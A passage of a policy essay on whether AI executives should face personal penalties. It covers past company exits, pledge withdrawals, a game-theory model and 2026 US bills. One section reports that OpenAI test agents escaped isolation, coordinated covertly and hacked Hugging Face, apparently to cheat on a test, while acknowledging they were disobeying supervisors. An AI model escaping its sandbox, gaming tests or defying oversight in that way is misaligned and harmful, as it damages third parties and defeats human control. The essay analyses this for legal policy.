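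Downs, Rocke and Barsoom proposed a different solution in 1998, in which a few committed states agree on strict rules first and admit others later, once they are willing to accept those rules. This suits a problem that a few countries can largely solve alone. Frontier AI may be one, because so few countries have companies that can train the most capable models. But the small group would have to include the United States and China, because neither would gain much protection from an agreement that the other refused to join.

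## When personal penalties drive companies out of a country or a pledge

A company can usually leave much faster than a state. States must give a year's notice before leaving the International Criminal Court, but the social network X closed its Brazilian office the day after a judge threatened its representative with arrest. When governments threatened people at Telegram, Google and Apple, the companies stayed and changed their behavior.

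| Company and country | Who was at risk | Size of the market | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| X in Brazil, 2024 | Its legal representative | More than 20 million users | Closed its office, then complied after Brazil blocked the service |
| Telegram in France, 2024 | Its founder and owner | A small part of nearly a billion users worldwide | Stayed and gave police far more user data |
| Google and Apple in Russia, 2021 | Local executives | About $2 billion a year for Google | Removed an opposition app within a day |

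### X in Brazil

Alexandre de Moraes, a judge on Brazil's Supreme Court, ordered X to block users linked to misinformation about the January 2023 riot, in which supporters of former president Jair Bolsonaro stormed the presidential palace, Congress and the court. X's owner, Elon Musk, refused and called the orders censorship, according to International IDEA's *Social media platform X is blocked in Brazil* (2024). X then published what it said was a secret order from de Moraes that threatened the company's representative, Rachel Nova Conceição, with arrest and a fine of 20,000 reais (about $3,650) a day, TechSpot reported.

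X complained that its Brazilian staff had no control over what the platform blocked, according to the Washington Examiner's *X closes Brazil office, citing judge’s ‘censorship orders’*. On 17 August 2024 it dismissed all of them, about 30 people according to Peoples Dispatch's *Elon Musk shuts down X office in Brazil*. Brazilians could still use the service, as ABC News' *X announces suspension of Brazil operations, alleging ‘censorship orders’* noted, so X kept its users while leaving no employee in Brazil for the judge to arrest.

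This worked for less than two weeks. De Moraes ordered X to appoint a new representative, and when it didn't, he had internet providers block the service on 30 August. He also froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, Musk's satellite internet business. Bluesky, a rival network, gained more than two million users in a week, most of them Brazilian. X gave in during September. It blocked the accounts, paid 28.6 million reais (about $5 million) in fines and appointed a representative, the same woman the judge had threatened. The service returned on 8 October.

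X closed its office in Brazil because of the threat to one employee, and returned because it had lost its users there. A government that threatens local staff needs another penalty once the company has removed them. Brazil could cut X off from a large market, but a small country that threatened an AI developer's only local employee might just lose the office.

### Telegram in France

French police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder and owner of the messaging app Telegram, at an airport near Paris on 24 August 2024. Investigating judges charged him with complicity in crimes committed through the app, including the spread of child sexual abuse images. The most serious charge carries up to 10 years in prison and a €500,000 fine, according to Vesti.bg's *Павел Дуров с провокативна шега за GTA VI*.

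Telegram could have left France without losing many users, but this wouldn't have freed Durov. In the stay-or-leave condition, λ was close to 1, so the company had little to gain by leaving. Less than a month after his arrest, Durov announced that Telegram would give the authorities users' IP addresses and phone numbers in response to valid legal requests (Fortune, 2024). The previous policy had allowed such disclosures only for terrorism suspects (Proto Thema, 2024).

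Telegram's own figures show how many requests it fulfilled.

| Country | January to September 2024 | October to December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 220 | 673 |
| United States | 14 | 886 |
| India | 6,992 | 7,649 |

The French figures come from The New Arab's *Surge in Telegram user data passed to French authorities*, which lists 4 requests in the first quarter, 6 in the second and 210 in the third, when the arrest took place. The American figures are calculated from totals in 404 Media's *Telegram Hands U.S. Authorities Data on Thousands of Users*, and the Indian ones from Gizmodo's *After Founder’s Arrest, Telegram Began Sharing Info on Thousands More Users*. 404 Media's *Telegram Gave Authorities Data on More than 20,000 Users* reports that Telegram handed over data on 22,777 users worldwide in the first three months of 2025, up from 5,826 a year earlier.

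Telegram denies that the arrest changed its behavior. It told AFP in July 2026 that the French authorities had simply begun to address their requests correctly (Ion 2026, *Pavel Durov, audiat din nou în dosarul din Franța privind activitatea Telegram*). That may explain part of the French increase, but not the broader policy or the American increase. Police may also have sent more requests once they heard that Telegram was answering, so the figures probably overstate how much more willing it became to cooperate. India's figures show that Telegram could already answer thousands of requests when it wanted to, and even there the quarterly rate roughly tripled.

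The new policy has helped French prosecutors. In November 2026 a Paris court tried seven members of a Telegram channel that had called for the rape and murder of women. Investigators had used data from Telegram to identify 58 members, according to Lautier's *Sept masculinistes jugés à Paris, Telegram a livré leurs données*. Durov has said Telegram would rather leave France than accept some of the government's demands, but the company was still answering French investigators.

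Russia has had much less success with Durov. In July 2026 it charged him with aiding terrorism, alleging that Ukrainian spies used Telegram to recruit young Russians for attacks. Telegram responded with a picture of him making an obscene gesture, according to Khaleej Times' *Russia charges Telegram founder Durov with aiding terrorism* (2026). Russia did not have Durov in custody, since he lives in Dubai. It also had little market access left to take away, because it had already restricted the app and Russians needed special software to reach it.

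### Google and Apple in Russia

Russia had more success in 2021, when it threatened people who were already in Moscow. That August, its internet regulator ordered Apple and Google to stop offering an app made by allies of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny, according to Meduza (2021). The app recommended candidates who might beat the ruling party in September's parliamentary election. Both companies were still offering the app on 16 September, when the regulator threatened them with large fines.

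Miller and Menn (2022), in *Putin's prewar moves against U.S. tech giants laid groundwork for crackdown*, investigated how Apple and Google came to remove a protest-vote app from their stores. According to AppleInsider's *Russian agents threatened Apple and Google employees over protest vote apps*, Russian agents went to the homes of local executives and gave them 24 hours to get the app removed or face prison. Google moved its executive to a hotel under an assumed name, but the agents found the room. Both companies removed the app within hours.

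*Apple and Google's removal of opposition voting app in Russia draws ire* (Meyer, 2021) reports that a person close to Google confirmed the threat of prison. RFE/RL reported that people outside Russia could still download the app. The companies therefore complied only as far as the agents could force them to.

Google could have afforded to lose the Russian market. Its local subsidiary had revenue of 134.3 billion rubles in 2021, according to Interfax (2022), less than 1 percent of its parent company's. But the stay-or-leave condition assumes that a company can leave before the penalty is imposed, and Google couldn't get its Moscow staff safely out of the country in 24 hours.

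Fines on the company worked less well. At the end of 2021 Russia fined Google 7.2 billion rubles, about 5 percent of its Russian subsidiary's revenue for the year, for failing to remove other banned content. Fortune (2022) reported that bailiffs were still trying to collect the money the following May. By then Russia had invaded Ukraine, and Google had stopped selling advertising in Russia. After the authorities seized its bank account, the subsidiary prepared for bankruptcy, although Russians could still use Google's free services. The war and the seizure explain this departure better than the threats to staff eight months earlier.

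Governments can also make it harder for a company to keep its people out of the government's reach. A 2021 Russian law, which critics called a "hostage-taking" law, requires large foreign internet companies to open a local office. Such rules also have ordinary uses, such as giving courts someone to deliver orders to.

France threatened Durov to investigate child abuse, whereas Russia wanted an election guide removed when it threatened executives. PEN America's *Russia Effectively Blackmailed Apple, Google Into Removing Voting App* described the Russian threats as a way to pressure employers into censorship. The main difference in procedure was that Durov had lawyers, a formal charge and the right to appeal, while agents came to the door of Google's executive. Even so, the French threat worked long before a court had decided whether Durov was guilty, and his case was still open in July 2026.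 If an AI law allowed officials to jail a developer's local staff, a government could use it to demand a model's weights or censor a chatbot's answers. Requiring a judge to approve the charge and publish the reasons would make this harder, but only in countries with independent courts.

### Leaving American stock markets

The effects of personal liability are harder to see when companies leave slowly and for several reasons. After Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, which made executives certify their company's accounts, more companies left American public markets. In *Why Do Firms Go Dark?*, Leuz, Triantis and Wang (2008) studied companies that stopped filing reports with the SEC while investors continued to trade their shares. A company with fewer than 300 registered shareholders could generally do this. It then no longer had to file audited accounts, and its chief executive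 no longer had to certify them.

The number of companies going dark jumped after the Act, and Leuz, Triantis and Wang attributed most of the jump to it. Some companies were in financial trouble or wanted to avoid the cost of complying. The people who controlled others seemed to want less outside scrutiny, especially where shareholders had weak protection. Share prices fell sharply when companies announced they were going dark, so investors apparently didn't think the savings made up for what they were losing.

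The study doesn't measure how many executives left because they feared prison. The companies that went dark were mostly small, which fits cost better than fear of prison as an explanation. Auditors and new internal controls take a bigger share of a small company's revenue, while the threat of prison is much the same at companies of any size. However, large companies usually had too many shareholders to go dark, so the fact that they stayed is only weak evidence that their executives weren't worried.

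The timing of the departures doesn't show which rule drove companies away either. Executives had to certify accounts from August 2002, while the SEC repeatedly postponed the expensive rules on internal controls for small companies. A company that left in 2003 could have been avoiding certification, which was already required, or the costs it expected later. The costs seem the more likely reason, because prosecutors rarely brought cases based mainly on a false certification.

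Foreign companies had another motive for leaving. Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz (2010), in *Why Do Foreign Firms Leave U.S. Equity Markets?*, found that those that left after Sarbanes-Oxley generally no longer needed outside money to grow. An American listing had become less valuable to them, so they had less reason to accept any of its rules. AI developers, by contrast, currently need enormous amounts of outside money for chips and data centers.

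### What foreign companies say about South Korea

Business groups often warn that companies will leave a country that prosecutes executives. The American Chamber of Commerce in Korea has long named criminal liability for chief executives as one reason multinationals put their Asian headquarters elsewhere. It counts fewer than 100 regional headquarters in South Korea and about 5,000 in Singapore. But the gap existed before the Serious Accidents Punishment Act took effect in 2022, and the chamber also blames taxes and rigid labor rules. In the chamber's 2024 survey, members still ranked South Korea second only to Singapore as a place for a regional headquarters.

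In July 2025 the European chamber went further, warning that companies might withdraw from South Korea over a different labor bill that could expose employers to criminal penalties. Critics of California's SB 1047 had similarly predicted that AI developers would leave the state. Such warnings are easy to make and may help weaken a bill, so they are poor evidence of what companies will do.

Investment decisions can differ from the warnings, as they did at S-Oil, a refining company that Saudi Aramco controls. An explosion at its refinery in Ulsan killed a worker in May 2022, and the authorities investigated its Saudi chief executive under the new law. That November, while the investigation was still open, S-Oil approved a petrochemical project in Ulsan worth about $7 billion. Prosecutors decided in 2023 not to charge the chief executive.

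National figures are less clear. Foreigners pledged to invest $34.6 billion in South Korea in 2024, up from $29.5 billion in 2021, the year before the law took effect. But less than half as much money arrived in 2024 as was pledged, and the amount that arrived was lower than in 2023. Neither the pledges nor the arrivals show how many investments the law prevented.

Individual executives may be more reluctant than their companies to work in a country where they could face personal penalties. South Korea barred Kaher Kazem, the head of General Motors' Korean subsidiary, from leaving the country during an investigation into its use of subcontracted workers. A court gave him a suspended prison sentence in 2023. General Motors kept making cars there, but other managers might reasonably have hesitated to take his old job.

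### Pledges that cost nothing to drop

A company that leaves a country loses customers, and one that leaves a stock exchange loses access to investors. A company that drops a voluntary AI pledge may face only some criticism. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards couldn't keep up with its models. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 removed that promise, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that pausing would do little good while less careful developers carried on.

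A personal penalty for breaking Anthropic's old promise to pause probably wouldn't have kept that promise in place. The company changed it openly, so there would have been no breach to punish. The penalty would have given its executives another reason to change the promise early, or never to promise a pause.

In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how developers can comply with the AI Act. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

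Despite its refusal, Meta still has the same legal duties under the Act and can face the same fines, but it has to find its own way of showing that it complies. Meta earns almost a quarter of its revenue in Europe and has kept its social networks there, but it has sometimes withheld AI models. In 2024 it said it wouldn't release its next models that could process images as well as text in the EU, because the rules were too unpredictable. This kind of partial exit is easier for an AI developer than closing an office, and governments may find it harder to punish.

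### A model in which developers may refuse to commit

If anyone can refuse a pledge, punishing those who sign and then cheat might only discourage people from signing. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses a mathematical model to examine when such a system could still work.

Two developers race to build an AI system that will earn a large prize. In each round, they either follow safety precautions or skip them. Precautions cost money, and a developer that skips them works s times as fast. But a developer that always skips them has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned.

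In the main example, s is 1.5, the prize is worth 10,000 and a careful developer needs 100 rounds to finish. If p is 50 percent, the model gives a developer these average payoffs per round.

| The developer | If its rival follows precautions | If its rival skips them |
|---|---|---|
| Follows precautions | 51 | 0.6 |
| Skips precautions | 76.2 | 38.5 |

This is another prisoners' dilemma, but it disappears when skipping precautions is safe enough or dangerous enough. Ignoring the small costs and earnings along the way, two careful developers do better than two reckless ones if

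p > 1 − 1/s

Han and colleagues assume that developers tend to copy those who earn more. Careful behavior then spreads without any penalty only if

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

With an s of 1.5, these limits are about 33 and 78 percent.

| Probability of disaster (p) | Better for the two developers | What they mostly do without penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Skipping precautions | Skip them |
| 33% to 78% | Following precautions | Skip them |
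| Above 78% | Following precautions | Follow them |

Punishing every developer that skips precautions would help in the middle range, but below 33 percent it would stop developers from taking risks that benefit them both. Regulators often can't tell which range applies, because nobody knows how dangerous a new technology is until people have used it.

In Han and colleagues' model, two developers choose whether to commit to taking precautions, and the commitment takes effect only if both agree. If one then skips precautions, the other developer or an outside institution can slow it down as punishment. Developers that refuse to commit face no punishment.

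Han and colleagues calculated which strategies would become common among 100 developers. At low risk, the developers that did best refused to commit and openly skipped precautions. In much of the middle range of risk, the most common developers committed, kept their promise and punished those that broke theirs. At high risk, developers mostly took precautions without needing a commitment. Unlike punishing everyone, the voluntary system did not discourage useful risks, and it produced more careful behavior in the middle range when punishment was costly to carry out.

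In the middle range, a developer does worse by refusing to commit, because committed developers won't take precautions if a rival refuses. In the example with a 50 percent risk, two developers that commit and keep their word get 51 each. If one refuses, both skip precautions and get 38.5 each. The developer that refuses would get 76.2 only if its rival still took precautions.

The punishment also has to slow the cheat more than it slows the developer imposing it. In the favorable case, the cheat's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5, while the punishing developer's falls only from 1 to 0.7, so the developer overtakes the cheat. In an unfavorable case, the punishing developer's speed falls from 1 to 0, and cheats become more common. An outside institution can avoid this problem because it isn't in the race.

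In the model, a disaster costs the reckless developer its earnings but harms nobody else, so "better" in the table means better for the two developers. If the model counted harm to the public, precautions would be worthwhile at a much lower probability of disaster. Much of the advantage of skipping precautions comes from finishing sooner, because the model compares earnings per round.

The punishment in the model falls on the developer, not on a person, so the result may not carry over to personal penalties. Slowing a company down takes away the lead it hoped to gain by cheating, but fining its chief executive leaves that lead intact. The fine deters cheating only if the executive controls the decision and can't pass the cost to the company. Each race in the model also has only two developers, and each can tell whether the other cheated. Real developers could hide a skipped safety test. Han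 and colleagues expect similar results with more developers, but they didn't test commitments among larger groups.

Developers in the model also can't withdraw from a commitment partway through the race. Anthropic could, because it wrote its own policy and needed nobody's permission to change it. A pledge would be closer to the model if signatories had to give several months' notice before leaving and remained liable for breaches during that time. But a longer notice period would give Meta and other reluctant companies another reason not to sign, unless signing brought them something they couldn't get otherwise.

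## Bills and proposals to punish individuals in AI companies

Some American legislators want to write personal penalties into law because a developer can't cancel a law the way Anthropic canceled its promise to pause. In 2024, California considered a bill that could have sent executives to prison for lying about safety. Two federal bills from the fall of 2026 would go further.

### California's perjury clause

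California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and aimed to stop them from causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Early versions would have required each developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify the company's compliance every year under penalty of perjury, which carries two to four years in prison in California.

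In June 2024 the startup investor Y Combinator organized a letter warning that developers could go to jail if they didn't foresee how other people would misuse their software. Wiener called this false, and he was right about the law, because perjury means swearing to something important that you know is untrue. Neither an executive who honestly misjudged a model nor an engineer who signed nothing would have committed it.

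The critics' stronger objection was that the officer would have to swear to a vague standard. The bill required "reasonable assurance" that a model wouldn't cause a disaster, and experts disagreed about what could provide it. That would have made perjury hard to prove, but a cautious executive might still have refused to sign.

In August 2024 an Assembly committee removed the perjury clause and left the bill with no criminal penalties. Six days later OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Fear of prison can't explain that warning, because the criminal penalties were already gone. Wiener said that the bill covered any developer doing business in the state, so moving a company's offices elsewhere wouldn't have helped much.

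Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. According to the Los Angeles Times, he said it would give the public a "false sense of security" and didn't distinguish well enough between different uses of AI. Legislators had already removed the perjury clause, so the veto doesn't show what he thought of personal penalties. SB 53, which he signed a year later, also penalizes false statements about safety, but the company pays the penalty.

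### The superintelligence ban

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Anyone who violated or tried to get around the ban or the pause could spend up to 20 years in prison. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves it.

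The sponsors present the bill as a way to enforce safety commitments. Their announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), says that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all promised to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards, and accuses them of not acting on those promises. However, the bill would replace the companies' own stopping points with a single one set by Congress, and it wouldn't punish anyone for breaking a company's promise.

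That stopping point is hard to locate. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity also counts. The word "matches" makes the first definition much broader than the usual meaning of superintelligence, and some people would argue that today's best models already meet it. Developers also learn much of what a model can do by testing it after training, when they may already have committed the crime.

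The summary and the announcement differ on what the ban covers. In the summary, the new agency supervises the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. In the announcement, the ban extends to AI with such abilities. If an engineer found that a model resisted being shut down, that would be a defect to fix under the summary but possible evidence of a crime under the announcement.

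The summary also leaves out the mental state that prosecutors would have to prove. American courts usually assume that Congress meant to require some guilty knowledge when a crime carries a long prison sentence, so they probably wouldn't convict someone who had no idea what the model could do. The sponsors compare the 20-year maximum with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. One such law does allow up to 20 years, but only for someone who willfully takes part in or knowingly helps the nuclear program of a terrorist group or a state that sponsors terrorism. Similar wording would make the AI bill fairer, though a researcher could then avoid conviction by not testing a model for the forbidden abilities.

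The sponsors announced the bill without releasing its full text, and it was unclear how much support the bill had, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced a narrower bill on 1 October 2026. It would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, to people and companies whose AI agents break into computers.

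According to MeriTalk, a developer would be criminally and civilly liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. An operator, someone who runs an agent, would be liable for knowingly running one that recklessly causes hacking damage. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop developers and operators from committing hacking offenses.

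"Had reason to know" makes the developer's standard quite strict. Suppose a company never tests whether its agent can hack, although comparable agents can. Prosecutors could charge the company because it had reason to know about the ability, even if it didn't know. This removes the incentive to avoid finding out. But MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Hawley described a softer rule in a newspaper article, under which prosecutors could charge companies that know what their agents can do and don't create reasonable safeguards. An executive who was careless but not dishonest might therefore face prison under the "had reason to know" standard but not under the rule Hawley described.

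The operator's standard is also unclear because recklessness normally means knowingly taking a serious risk, and the law doesn't recognize an AI agent as having any state of mind. The sponsors presumably mean that the operator must be reckless, as Hawley suggested when he wrote of users who deploy agents "in a reckless way".

Murphy said the bill would force "the heads of big AI companies" to develop AI responsibly or face prison, but its text makes only partly clear that it would apply to them. In ordinary usage, the developer of OpenAI's agents is the company rather than its chief executive, so a prosecutor would need a rule that treats the executive as a developer too. General federal law already lets prosecutors charge people who help someone else commit a crime, but they must prove that the person intended to help, which would be difficult if an executive had only been careless.

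The bill could more easily apply to people Murphy didn't mention, such as an employee at a small business who sets an agent to work using the company's passwords and is its operator in every sense. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) notes that one large AI provider's contracts now make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a contract can't protect the provider from prosecution, but it could leave the customer paying for much of the damage.

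| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | AI Agent Accountability Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who could be punished | Any person or entity | Developers and operators of AI agents |
| Forbidden act | Developing or deploying superintelligence, breaking the pause, or trying to get around either | Failing to put reasonable safeguards in place, or running an agent that causes hacking damage |
| Mental state | None given in the sponsors' summary | Developer knew or had reason to know of the danger; operator knowingly ran the agent, with recklessness about the damage |
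| Penalty for a person | Up to 20 years in prison | Criminal and civil penalties based on existing hacking law |
| Position in early December 2026 | Announced in September; not law | Announced in October; not law |

Existing hacking law gives an idea of the penalties under the second bill. A first offense of intentionally breaking into a computer and recklessly damaging it is punishable by up to five years in prison if the victim loses at least $5,000. Hawley has said he wants to increase criminal penalties, so the bill's maximum might be higher.

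Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse. Hawley would also have to win over his own party. At a Senate hearing the day before he and Murphy announced their bill, most of the other Republicans stressed competition with China, as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported.

### Other bills in Congress

Most of the other federal AI bills of 2026 put duties on companies. The AI Kill Switch Act would make companies report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and keep the model and its activity records for investigators, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The bill would still make prosecutions easier, because it is hard to prove what an agent did once the company has deleted the records.

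On 7 October 2026, a House Democrat released a draft bill that would help victims sue developers for damages (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Senator Mark Warner and two other Democrats have introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*.

Hawley's GUARD Act, a bill on children's safety, has got further than his bill on hacking, and a Senate committee passed it unanimously. It would create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves, according to the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley. Legislators may find it easier to agree on criminal penalties when they can describe the forbidden result in a single sentence than when the penalties depend on "reasonable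 safeguards" against hacking, a standard that leaves far more for a jury to decide.

### Who could be charged over Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents with reduced safeguards in a supposedly isolated environment. The agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face and at least one other company, apparently to cheat on the test. More than 1,200 agents exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI hadn't approved, and about 700 carried out the attack, according to an investigation by the research group METR (summarized in Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

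At the Senate hearing, the law professor Paul Ohm suggested replacing the words "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports. He said the result would read like an indictment that included the defendant's confession. But no human at OpenAI told the agents to attack anyone, which makes it very hard to charge a person under existing law.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act mostly punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission. Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the department, said he wouldn't consider a charge under the current law. He also doubted that changing it would help, since such laws are supposed to treat all technologies the same way.

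Ballard Spahr (2026) suggests that a prosecutor might use the Act's clause on reckless damage against someone who runs a model that is good at hacking, with its safeguards turned off and some route to the internet. Doing so could count as ignoring a known risk. But recklessness is enough only for the damage. The defendant must still have entered the computer intentionally, and no court has decided how to judge that when an AI agent made the entry.

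Elimu Kajunju, an AI governance lawyer, argues that only the first company whose agents hacked someone could claim it didn't know they might. After several incidents, he thinks another one would be at least "knowing". This is a good argument that an executive who carelessly repeats the test is reckless, but a weaker argument that the executive intends the harm. A driver who speeds past a school knows that a child might step into the road, yet doesn't intend to hit one.

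Kajunju's argument also depends on what OpenAI's staff knew before July. Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own agents' intrusions only after the Hugging Face breach. Independent researchers have tied a May attack on RubyGems, a site for sharing software, to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI has said it is investigating. If someone at OpenAI knew that its agents had carried out the May attack and still approved another test without better isolation, the case against that person would be much stronger, but there is no public evidence that anyone did.

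According to Axios, the agents acknowledged in messages to one another that they were disobeying their human supervisors. If employees had written those messages, prosecutors could have used them to prove a guilty mind. But the agents' messages suggest that the supervisors hadn't agreed to the attack, which would probably help the defense.

The Hawley–Murphy bill would make the case easier to bring. It couldn't apply to the actual breach, because the US Constitution forbids Congress to punish acts that weren't crimes when they took place. If it had been in force that July, OpenAI would have been both developer and operator, because it built and ran the agents. It was testing their hacking ability, so it could hardly have denied having reason to know about that ability. The trial would have been mostly about whether the isolation and monitoring were reasonable.

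To convict an individual, prosecutors would also have to connect that person to the inadequate safeguards. The people described below are hypothetical because OpenAI's internal decisions haven't been disclosed in court.

| Person | Evidence a prosecutor would look for | Likely defense |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer who set up the test | Settings that left a route to the internet | Followed normal practice and had no say over whether the test went ahead |
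| Manager in charge of monitoring | Alerts that nobody acted on | Had too few staff to check them all |
| Executive who approved reduced safeguards | A signed approval and earlier results showing the danger | Relied on staff who said the environment was isolated |
| Chief executive | Warnings received, or requests for more security staff refused | Didn't know about this test |

The engineer would be the easiest person to link to the mistake but perhaps the least to blame for it. The executive who approved the reduced safeguards is a better target if records show that they were warned, because they could have postponed the test. Without a warning, the case would depend entirely on the bill's "reason to know" standard, and a jury might well decide that the executive reasonably relied on the company's specialists.

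Under the Sanders–Casar bill, prosecutors would have to prove that OpenAI's model was superintelligent or that someone had developed it during the pause, because the breach itself wouldn't be the crime. If a pause had been in force, continuing to train an advanced model might have been a crime whether or not any agent escaped. The bill could therefore apply to many more people than Hawley and Murphy's, including engineers who had nothing to do with the test.

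A perjury clause like the one in early versions of SB 1047 would be narrower. An executive would be guilty only if they had sworn that the company's test environments were safe while knowing that they weren't. Anthropic traced its own intrusions to a misunderstanding that had left some test environments unsealed. If that is accurate, an executive who had certified those environments in good faith would not have committed perjury.

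### Suing an executive for an order to stop

Civil courts may put pressure on individuals sooner than criminal courts do. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. Dickinson Wright reports that Uthmeier wants a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safety measures approved by a third party. Because the suit relies on consumer protection law, Uthmeier doesn't need to show that Altman intended to hack anyone.

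Such an order could lead to a personal penalty. In American courts an injunction against a company generally also binds officers who know about it, and a judge can fine or jail people who disobey. An executive would then be punished for defying a specific instruction, as under Britain's Online Safety Act. Hawley and Murphy's bill would allow similar lawsuits over hacking. But Uthmeier hasn't won his case yet, and a court may decide that consumer law doesn't let it supervise the training of AI models.

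Companies that use the same computer-crime and negligence laws against each other also face an obstacle. According to Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026), defendants in California can't escape civil liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own, but they can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack or that they took reasonable care. Hugging Face worked with OpenAI on repairs instead of suing.

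### The case for charging people

Giorgos Tsetis, who founded a hair supplement company and now invests in Anthropic and xAI, wants AI executives to be personally liable. In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Tsetis (2026) argues that company penalties are often just another expense, while executives can make billions from decisions that endanger other people. He also finds it inconsistent that an executive who misstates revenue to investors can be held personally responsible, while one who takes a serious risk with public safety generally can't.

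Tsetis says that liability changed how he ran his own company. He had a safety checklist of what to test, but being personally liable made him worry about what the list had missed and want to hear about problems early. This is one successful founder's experience, and he isn't neutral, though his investments make it less likely that he wants to harm the industry. If his employees also feared blame, they may have been less willing to put problems in writing.

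He would penalize only leaders who release AI they know to be seriously dangerous, ignore or underfund their safety teams, or hide problems from regulators and the public. The rule against hiding problems would be the easiest to write, since a court can compare what an executive knew with what they told the regulator. Underfunding would be the hardest to legislate against because nobody has established how much a safety team should cost.

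The economist Dean Baker goes further in Common Dreams. He thinks companies should be fully liable for the harm their AI causes and that their leaders should face possible prison sentences of many years. He compares careless testing to drunk driving, which the police punish even when the driver hits no one. But police can prove drunk driving with a breath test and a legal limit. AI regulators would first need something comparable, such as a ban on testing an agent's hacking ability on a machine connected to the internet.

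Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against uncontrolled AI, has also argued for making executives personally liable. The strongest evidence for his position still comes from other industries, because no country has yet tried prosecuting AI executives over safety.

### Unclear rules and political prosecutors

The most serious objection to the Hawley–Murphy bill is that nobody has defined what counts as a reasonable safeguard against hacking by an AI agent. Before July, OpenAI might have said that an isolated test environment was enough. After the breach, almost everyone would disagree, and a jury that knows the outcome may find it hard to judge the earlier decision fairly. The lack of a clear rule also helped the chief executive in South Korea's Aricell case.

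Legislators could deal with much of this by listing the precautions required for dangerous tests and letting a regulator update the list. But executives might then do only what is listed, which Tsetis thinks personal liability prevents. A law could reserve prison for knowingly skipping a listed precaution and use company liability for everything else.

Baker expects that the current attorney general, Todd Blanche, would bring a case against an AI company only in order to be paid to drop it, so he puts his hopes in the states rather than federal prosecutors. Whether or not that is fair to Blanche, an executive who could go to prison under a vague law would have a strong reason to please whoever controls the prosecutors. Officials could use this power to get political favors or changes to what a chatbot tells its users.

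Giving the power to the states spreads it out but doesn't remove the risk of unfair prosecutions. Most state attorneys general are elected, and prosecuting someone as famous as Altman brings publicity. An executive couldn't count on the courts to stop an unfair case, because defendants who claim selective prosecution have to show that the authorities spared similar people for an improper reason, and they very rarely succeed. Clear rules would help more, because a prosecutor has less freedom to choose a target when anyone can check who broke the rules.

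### Would China get ahead?

At the hearing, Senator Rick Scott of Florida said the United States had to stay competitive because the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life". Senator Joni Ernst of Iowa also warned against falling behind. Earlier that month, House Speaker Mike Johnson had said the country would "lose the race to China" if Congress smothered innovation.

This objection is much stronger against the Sanders–Casar bill. An American pause would stop American developers while Chinese ones carried on, unless China agreed to stop too. The sponsors want the government to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence everywhere, but the summary doesn't make the American pause conditional on those efforts succeeding. Researchers could also leave for countries without a ban, although the threat of 20 years in prison would discourage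 them from doing forbidden work before they left.

Hawley and Murphy's bill would leave companies free to build more capable models if they stopped those models from breaking into other people's computers. This would require staff and cause delays, but OpenAI has accepted similar burdens voluntarily. In response to one of the lawsuits over its agents, it pointed out that it had slowed development and held back a model that didn't meet its safety standards. Better isolation of models would probably also make it harder for foreign spies to steal American ones. Fear of prosecution could still make some executives overcautious, and nobody has measured how large that effect would be at an AI company.

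### Charging the company for failing to prevent harm

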